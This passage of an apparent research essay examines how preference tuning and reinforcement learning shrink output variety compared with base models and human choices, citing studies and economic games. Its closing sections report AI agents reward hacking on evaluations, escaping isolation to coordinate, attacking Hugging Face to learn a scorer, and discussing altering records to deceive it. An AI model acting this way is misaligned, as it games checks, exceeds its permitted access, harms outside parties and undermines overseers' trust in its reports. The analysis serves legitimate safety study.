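When the penalty is small, the tuned model almost always chooses the option that a slight majority of raters prefer. The density ratio for this one choice can't exceed 2, because A started with a probability of one half, but the ratios multiply over a series of such choices, as they did in the price negotiation.

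The formula describes the result of training to completion. In practice, according to Hubinger and colleagues, adding an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance. They also report that, at a given KL distance, a penalty raises the proxy reward but not the true reward. How much variety an assistant loses therefore depends on how long it is trained as well as on β.

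### Raters prefer familiar text

Part of the reward has nothing to do with quality. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters favor text that seems familiar, as psychologists have found that people do in general. They model the reward as

r(x) = r_true(x) + α ln P(x),

plus a noise term, where P(x) is the base model's probability for the response. To estimate α, they took 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a set of human ratings. Both responses in a pair answered the same prompt and had the same rating for correctness. Raters still tended to find the likelier response more helpful, and α came out at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

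Substituting this reward into the exponential rule gives

P\*(x) ∝ P(x)^γ · e^(r_true(x)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

The first factor acts like a temperature of 1/γ, because using log-likelihood as a reward sharpens the distribution. The second factor favors responses that raters consider better on their merits. Preference tuning therefore selects for both likelihood and usefulness.

If α is 0.57 and β is 0.1, γ is 6.7. For a one-word answer on which people split 60 to 40, this changes the split to 94 to 6 even if both answers are equally good. The effect is much smaller for longer answers, because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from log-likelihood per token, while γ applies to the probability of the whole response. In a 200-token response, a weight of 0.57 on the average log-likelihood per token equals a weight of about 0.003 on the total log-likelihood, so γ is only 1.03. There is good evidence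 that raters have this bias, but the measured bias seems too weak to explain a large loss of variety in long answers by itself.

### Measurements of lost variety

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) cites an early study in which Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF reduced variety both among answers to one prompt and between answers to different prompts. Later studies compared base models directly with their tuned versions.

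West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked Llama-3.1 and four tuned versions of it for random integers from 0 to 10. The base model's answers were fairly close to uniform, while the tuned models chose 7 far too often. People also favor 7, and it was the base model's most common answer by a smaller margin. Tuning seems to have exaggerated a human bias that the base model already had.

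They then had the models play rock paper scissors and a hiding game against a program that had access to the probability of each move and countered the most likely one. The table shows wins minus losses, in percentage points, for the 70-billion-parameter versions.

| Player | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, supervised fine-tuning only | −21.3 | 6.2 |
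| Tulu, all stages | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

In a small poetry contest, human judges picked the base model's poem as the most original on all four topics but never as the most pleasant. The judges' overall preferences correlated with pleasantness (0.34) but not with originality (−0.08), which fits the idea that raters prefer familiar writing.

The loss can be extreme when a user asks for a single random choice. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o for a random integer from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 in 78% of calls. That is a density ratio of 78 relative to a uniform choice.

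They also gave GPT-4o survey questions along with descriptions of imaginary respondents. For 57% of the combinations they repeated, it gave the same answer all 50 times. One real person might do so too, but these descriptions listed only six attributes, such as age and party, and people who share all six still disagree. The pooled answers had a total variation distance of 0.46 from real survey results. (This distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of answers.)

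On simpler tests in which the prompt stated the target distribution, tuning raised the average distance from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B. Even before tuning, the models weren't reliable samplers.

Different companies' models may also converge on the same answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that when 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the responses formed two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues repeated the test with 15 newer models in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) and dispute this description. They found rivers in 80.5% of the responses, weavers in 13.6%, and many rarer comparisons. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

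They also criticize the original similarity measure, which counted two responses as convergent if their similarity exceeded 0.8. Between 20% and 32% of response pairs that expressed different ideas also passed that threshold. Pairs of responses to the same prompt passed two to three times as often, so some of the convergence is real.

The models are clearly repetitive, but we can't tell from these data how far their choices have moved from people's, because neither study asked people to write metaphors. If 60% of people would choose a river, the models' density ratio for that idea is only 1.3, but if 5% would, it is 16.

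### Which stage of training causes the loss

Karouzos and colleagues measured how much a model's answers differed in meaning at each stage of training. They used Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released the intermediate versions, and sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks. The table shows each stage's effect on this variety as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
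|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Skipped | Skipped | −7 | 93% |

Preference tuning here means direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. DPO reduced variety much more in Instruct than in Think, which already had little. Think had been trained on reasoning written by just two other models, while Instruct's examples came from more sources. The comparison is imperfect because Instruct's fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model and restored some of the variety that Think had lost.

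Other models show losses at several stages of training. In Jang and colleagues' tests of OLMo-2, the distance from the target distribution rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. In a poetry test by Zhang and colleagues, the variety score of a 70-billion-parameter Tulu model fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that supervised fine-tuning can raise or lower variety toward a target, depending on the model and the data. Preference tuning is therefore only one cause of lost variety, and training on narrow examples can reduce it more.

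Fine-tuning on other models' answers also changes what the model imitates. A model trained on answers from two AI teachers imitates those teachers, so sampling from it faithfully does not directly ensure that its answers resemble people's.

Some of the lost variety consists of wrong answers, which aren't worth keeping. To exclude them, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among correct answers alone. By this measure, 83% of the loss remained on a test of following exact instructions, and 38% on a set of programming problems. In creative writing, Think and Instruct lost 63% of the base model's variety, but an AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

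### What temperature, prompts and training can restore

If preference tuning only sharpened the base model, a higher temperature could undo it. Raising P^γ·e^(r_true/β) to the power 1/γ, which is a temperature of γ, gives

P(x)·e^(r_true(x)/(βγ)).

This cancels the bias toward familiar text but only weakens the effect of the rest of the reward. It also assumes that the temperature applies to whole answers, whereas the usual setting applies to each token.

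The temperatures required can also be very high. Jang and colleagues found that when a prompt asked GPT-4o for a random choice, its first choice could lead its second by more than 14 nats, or odds of over a million to one. They calculate that turning a 14-nat lead into a 70/30 split takes a temperature of about 17, but the interface allowed at most 2. At 2, the second choice would have a probability of only about 0.1%.

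A temperature of 17 would ruin the text anyway. Suppose 50,000 irrelevant tokens each have a log-probability 20 nats below the top token's. Their combined probability is about 0.01% at temperature 1 but 99.99% at temperature 17. West and Potts found a milder version of this problem when they raised the temperature of the 8-billion-parameter tuned models until the entropy of the next token was at least as high as the base model's. The tuned models' integers were still less uniform than the base model's, apparently because much of the added randomness went to invalid answers.

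Prompting can recover more of the variety lost in preference tuning. Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, in which the user asks the model for several responses and a probability for each. The most likely reply to this request is a varied list, so even a model that always gives its most likely reply can produce variety. With this prompt, the tuned Tulu model kept about 67% of its base model's variety in poetry, compared with 24% when asked for one poem at a time. When Claude 4 Sonnet listed US states with probabilities, the average over ten trials was close to the states' frequencies in a large collection of training text, with a KL divergence of 0.12.

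GPT-4o's survey error fell from 0.46 to 0.22 when Jang and colleagues asked it to describe how the public would answer instead of playing one respondent at a time. A random number generator could then draw answers from the description. The error is still large, but tuning had evidently left much of the model's knowledge about human variety intact. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) uses a related method for biased coin flips, in which the model accepts or rejects proposed flips so that the accepted ones match a target. This reduced the model's bias, whereas rewording the prompt alone did not do so reliably.

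Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use can't solve the problem alone, which looks too strong. Their main test was to make Think answer without its reasoning step, which restored no variety on nearly all tasks, but they didn't try verbalized sampling. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably raised their measure of variety.

Developers can also try to prevent the loss, and *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes several methods. DivPO keeps good but rare responses in the preference data, Spectrum Tuning trains on many different valid outputs, and CRPO rewards novelty and surprise as well as quality. These methods may produce more varied answers without matching the human proportions that Taylor's guarantee depends on.

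### Whether reinforcement learning only sharpens

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks often gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a base model solves a problem in 20% of attempts. Of the distributions that always solve it, the one with the lowest KL divergence from the base model keeps the correct solutions in their original proportions and makes each five times as likely. This is a 0.2-quantilizer with correctness as its utility function, and its KL divergence from the base model is ln 5, or about 1.6 nats.

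This kind of reward creates less pressure toward a single text than a preference score does, because all correct solutions get the same score. That may be why the last stage of Think's training slightly increased variety even though it had no KL penalty. RL-Zero's 93% is weaker evidence that such training preserves variety, because the training may have kept the variety partly by changing the model little. Its versions solved 49% to 61% of grade-school mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model.

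Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. Two papers, one by Karan and Du and one by Talwar and colleagues, summarize the evidence for the second view. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that the training raised accuracy on single attempts but reduced variety, and that the base model already gave high probability to most of the trained models' reasoning. He and colleagues (2025) found that base models solved more problems than trained ones when both had many attempts. They also found that GRPO, the reinforcement learning method in Karan and Du's comparison, pushes probability toward solutions that the base model already ranks highly.

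The gains also depend little on the quality of the reward. Talwar and colleagues cite studies in which mathematical reasoning improved with rewards weakly or even negatively related to correctness, and in which training on a single example produced most of the gain from training on thousands. These results are easier to explain if the base model already had the ability.

However, when a test allows many attempts, a base model has more chances to reach the right final answer through faulty reasoning. Both Karan and Du, and Talwar and colleagues, also ran their own experiments on small models, so their results are weak evidence about much longer training on much larger ones.

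The two sides may also be counting different units, single steps or whole solutions. Suppose a solution takes five steps, and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time, so it solves the problem once in 100,000 attempts. If training on easier problems raises each step to 90%, the model solves this one 59% of the time. Each step is only nine times as likely as before, which looks like sharpening, but the whole solution is 59,000 times as likely, and the base model would practically never have produced it. A quantilizer of whole solutions would need a q of about one in 59,000 to match that increase.

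### What is left of the quantilizer's guarantee

A sampler at temperature 1 is still a 1-quantilizer of the tuned model's own distribution, but the base model's imitation of people is not alone a reason to trust that distribution. The tuned model resembles a quantilizer in a way that low-temperature sampling does not, because it favors outputs that people judge to be better. But the exponential rule sets no fixed limit on how much more likely tuning can make an output.

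Suppose people nearly always take one ordinary action and take a rare one once in a million times. The table shows how often a model tuned with β = 0.1 would take the rare action, depending on how often raters prefer it to the ordinary one.

| Comparisons in which raters prefer the rare action | Probability after tuning |
|---|---|
| 25% | 1 in 59 billion |
| 40% | 1 in 58 million |
| 60% | 1 in 17,000 |
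| 75% | 5.6% |
| 90% | 99.97% |

A 0.1-quantilizer would take the rare action at most once in 100,000 times, whatever the raters thought of it. Preference tuning protects better than this against acts raters dislike, but much less well against acts they mistakenly approve of. The tuned model's moderation therefore depends mainly on the raters' judgment, and no longer on how rarely people do something.

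Tuning with a pass/fail rule would keep the limit. Korbak and colleagues describe one that gives unacceptable texts zero probability and leaves the rest in their original proportions. The result is a quantilizer whose q is the share of the base model's output that passes. If 99% of it passes, no text becomes more than about 1% more likely than before.

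## How closely model choices match human choices

Plain sampling gives a guarantee relative to people only if the model makes each choice about as often as people do. Economic games are a convenient way to check this, because they offer few options and researchers have already recorded how large numbers of people play them. The check has to compare how often each option is chosen, not just the average choice. If half of people give away nothing and half give away everything, a model that always gives away half matches the average but makes a choice that no person made.

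### A test that favors the most common choice

Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *A Turing Test*, had versions of ChatGPT answer personality surveys and play games about trust, fairness, risk, altruism and cooperation. They compared the results with those of 108,314 people from more than 50 countries, according to Scimex's *Is ChatGPT a better person than you?*. The abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are chatbots better than we are?* (2024), reports that GPT-4's behavior was statistically indistinguishable from a random human's. Where the chatbots differed from typical human behavior, they tended to be more altruistic and cooperative, as if maximizing the average of their own payoff and their partner's.

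The test asked how common the model's choices were among people. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) points out that an agent gets the best possible score on this measure by always taking the most common human action. In the earlier example of three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average human probability of a random person's action is

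0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38.

Greedy decoding scores 0.5, a higher score than people get, which makes it appear more human even though half of all people choose one of two actions that it never takes.

GPT-4 could therefore pass the test even if its choices varied less than people's. The University of Michigan, where Mei works, describes ChatGPT's personalities and preferences as "much narrower than the human distribution".

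*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) compared four families of models with the same human data and found departures in different directions.

| Game | Significant differences from people |
|---|---|
| Dictator (divide money with a passive partner) | GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen gave more |
| Ultimatum, making the offer | Qwen offered more |
| Ultimatum, answering the offer | GPT, Qwen and Llama accepted less |
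| Public goods (pay into a shared pot) | DeepSeek paid in more, Qwen less |
| Bomb risk | GPT and Llama took less risk, DeepSeek and Qwen more |

In the bomb game, a player earns money for each box opened but loses everything if one of them holds the bomb. With 100 boxes, opening k of them earns k(100 − k)/100 on average, which is highest at k = 50. DeepSeek and Qwen mostly opened exactly 50, as a maximizer of expected earnings would, although 50 is also an obvious round number.

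### The 11–20 game

Models may also make human-like choices in well-known games because their training data describes those games. Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) therefore used a less familiar game in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*. Two players each request a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive that amount. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20. The models could hardly ever recite the rules of this game, but they recited the rules 75% to 100% of the time for a classic game that tests the same kind of reasoning.

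The researchers ran eight models 1,000 times each and compared them with 108 people from the original experiment. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JS(S, P) = ½·KL(S‖M) + ½·KL(P‖M), where M is the average of S and P.

It is zero when two distributions are identical and reaches its maximum, ln 2 (about 0.693), when they have no choices in common. The last three models in the table had extra training on human choices.

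| Model | Usual request | Divergence from people |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Almost always 20 | 0.563 |
| GPT-4 | Always 19 | 0.503 |
| Llama 3 70B | 19 or 20 | 0.423 |
| GPT-3.5 | Varied, often 12, 15 or 16 | 0.417 |
| Centaur | Varied, often 11, 18, 19 or 20 | 0.201 |
| GPT-3.5, trained on this game | Close to people | 0.030 |
| GPT-4o, trained on this game | Close to people | 0.015 |

These divergences imply that about 12% of people requested 19 and about 6% requested 20, so the density ratio relative to people was about 8 for GPT-4 and about 16 for Claude 3 Sonnet.

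The typical human request was 17. If a third of people chose 17, an agent that always did so would have a divergence of only 0.32. So sharpening alone doesn't explain the results for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, because their requests varied less than people's and also settled on a different number. Temperature doesn't explain them either, since the main runs used 0.5 and a temperature of 1 gave about the same results. GPT-3.5's requests, by contrast, varied more than people's and often fell on numbers that people rarely pick.

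GPT-4's request for 19 wasn't especially profitable. It earns the bonus only when the other player asks for 20, so against these people it would average about 19 + 0.06 × 20 = 20.2, barely more than the 20 that any player can guarantee.

Small changes in the setup could matter more than changes in the rules. GPT-4 switched from 19 to 20 when the researchers wrote the prompt in Chinese, but it kept requesting 19 in two variants of the game. When they repeated the experiment six months later, Claude 3 Sonnet had switched from 20 to 19. Giving the models the personal details of real respondents did not make their choices more varied.

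Training on the game itself nearly removed the difference, and GPT-4o was then statistically indistinguishable from people. But its 108 training examples had the same distribution of choices as the test, so this is weak evidence that it would match people elsewhere. A second set of GPT-4o runs also differed from the first by 0.06, four times the reported distance between GPT-4o and people.

Even a close match between model and human choices leaves rare actions untested. The density ratio for a rare action can be large even when the overall divergence is small, and a sample of 108 people would almost certainly not include an action that people take once in 10,000 times.

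All of these models are old by 2026 standards. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) divides the research into studies that find human-like behavior in aggregate and studies that find models becoming more deterministic as they get more capable. If models keep becoming more deterministic, newer ones should be worse at sampling from the distribution of human choices, even if they analyze the games better.

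These comparisons don't show how much of the departure comes from preference tuning, because none of them follows one model from its base version onward. Jang and colleagues did find that base models matched a requested distribution more closely than their tuned versions did, but the prompt stated that distribution, so the models didn't have to know how people behave.

### Centaur, a model trained on human choices

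Marcel Binz and colleagues trained Centaur directly on human choices by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 on a dataset called Psych-101. Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think* describes the dataset as more than ten million decisions by over 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments. *Centaur: A model without a theory* acknowledges that Centaur predicted people's next choices better than existing cognitive models in 159 of the 160 experiments, but disputes what this contributes to theory.

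Predicting one choice at a time is easier than behaving like a person throughout an experiment. Suppose people choosing between two buttons repeat their previous choice 95% of the time. A model that always predicts a repeat is right 95% of the time. But if the model plays 100 rounds itself, always repeating its previous choice, it never switches, whereas a person switches about five times. Musslick (2025) reports this kind of gap for Centaur, whose predictions were very accurate but whose own behavior "systematically diverges from human data".

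In the 11–20 game, Centaur's divergence from human choices was 0.201, less than half that of most of the ready-made models, so training on human choices seems to have helped. The training also restored variety to the model's choices. But Centaur requested 11, an uncommon choice among people, more than 10% of the time, and it requested 17 less often than 11.

Other critics object to calling Centaur a model of the mind. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that matching people's outputs doesn't establish that a system thinks as they do, and *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step toward a model of behavior without cognition. Taylor's guarantee requires only the right probabilities, but this objection affects how far to trust Centaur's probabilities outside the experiments. *Not Even Wrong* argues that Centaur would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity,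 so a good fit to familiar tasks gives little reason to expect its choices to match people's in new ones.

### Agents that cheat on their tasks

Economic games offer only permitted actions, but an agent on an open-ended task can also break the rules, which is a more serious departure from human behavior.

In June 2026, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids as cheating. It detected cheating by Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts.

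| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the informative long tasks. METR also thinks the cheating rate can depend on how the instructions are worded.

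A larger incident followed in July, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. OpenAI intended to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Their main aim appears to have been learning how the automated scorer worked. They recognized that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway.

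The share of agents that joined the attack depends on which agents are counted. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000, it was at most 3.5%. It was about 58% among agents that used the message board, and over 90% among the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack and were still active. The agents didn't choose independently, since hundreds changed course after one shared a method that worked. The 700 that joined are therefore closer to one observation than to 700 when estimating how often such an attack would happen.

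The details are also less certain than the main events, because the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. To classify the transcripts, they used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident.

### Whether people would do the same

People cheat on tests and break into computers, so both acts are within the range of human behavior. The density ratio depends on how often people would do these things in the model's position. METR compares Sol's cheating with that of other models but gives no rate for people.

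A fairly small experiment could set a useful limit on the human cheating rate. If 300 people attempted the same tasks and none cheated, that rate would very probably be below 1%. A model that cheated in 30% of its attempts would then have a density ratio of at least 30.

Matching the incentives would be harder. A person who attacks another company's computers risks prosecution, and someone with a broken task can usually report it and stop. Many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had tasks that, unknown to the benchmark's developers, were impossible to complete as intended. A fair comparison would also give people impossible tasks, an automated scorer, and a channel full of colleagues who were already cheating. Some people would probably join in. But an attack by hundreds of participants over several days requires many such decisions in a row, and that sequence could be extremely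 rare among people even if each decision were fairly common.

The agents also behaved differently from one another. A comment on the LessWrong page for *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* points to one that recognized the activity as malicious and did not take part.

### Why agents depart from human conduct

Four explanations predict different results if researchers ran a base model, its reward-trained version and people on the same tasks.

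| Explanation | Base model and trained version | Effect of a longer run | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward training | Trained version cheats much more | None needed | More cheating, aimed at the score |
| Unfamiliar situations | Both make errors | None, if the situation stays the same | Errors with no common aim |
| Accumulated drift in long runs | Both drift | Departures increase | Similar at first, different later |
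| Imitation of people who cheat | Similar rates | Depends on what the record contains | Similar rates |

The agents' conduct at Hugging Face was far too organized to be a random response to an unfamiliar situation. Accumulated drift doesn't explain it well either. Agents that discovered the message board during the attack joined very quickly, so they evidently didn't need a long history of their own, though they could read what others had written over several days.

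The agents' focus on the scorer is consistent with training on rewards. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the required answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check their methods, so they kept looking for ways to deceive it. When they discussed altering the record of their actions, the reasoning that METR saw was about fooling the automated scorer rather than people. OpenAI traces the activity mainly to a research model from reinforcement learning runs that began in May and June. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI lists reward hacking, or pursuing a high score by unintended means, as a common training problem and warns that persistence can amplify misalignment.

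Agents volunteered for experiments that could make them fail their own tasks but might help the group, which an agent trained only to raise its own score shouldn't do. The sacrifice may have been small, since some of them already considered their own score lost. Imitation could also explain the volunteering, because people often make sacrifices for a group. It could explain how quickly agents joined in, too. A faithful imitator that reads a long record of cheating should predict more cheating, just as it writes more bugs after buggy code.

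Reward training and imitation can also work together. Suppose an imitator solves a task honestly with probability h and cheats successfully with probability c, and the scorer can't tell the difference. Among the attempts that pass, the share of cheating is

c/(h + c).

If people pass a task honestly 50% of the time and by cheating 0.1% of the time, about 0.2% of passing attempts are cheats. If the task is impossible to pass honestly, every passing attempt is a cheat. A quantilizer that keeps only passing attempts would then cheat every time, even if it drew from a perfect model of human behavior. Training a model on those attempts could make it cheat often, even though people rarely do.

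Commenters on LessWrong blame much of the cheating on impossible tasks, which make up an estimated 30% to 40% of ExploitGym's target programs. These tasks were probably an important trigger, but that doesn't show which explanation is right, because people may also cheat more when honest work can't succeed. ExploitGym also can't be the whole cause, since Sol cheated on METR's own software tasks too.

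The evidence favors reward training as the main reason the agents pursued the score so persistently, while imitation is a plausible source of their methods and group behavior. Comparing the same model before and after reward training would test this directly, but METR couldn't do so because it had no access to the main model and its agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behavior arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that, shortly before that agreement, METR had urged AI companies to investigate serious incidents for these causes, preferably with independent researchers.
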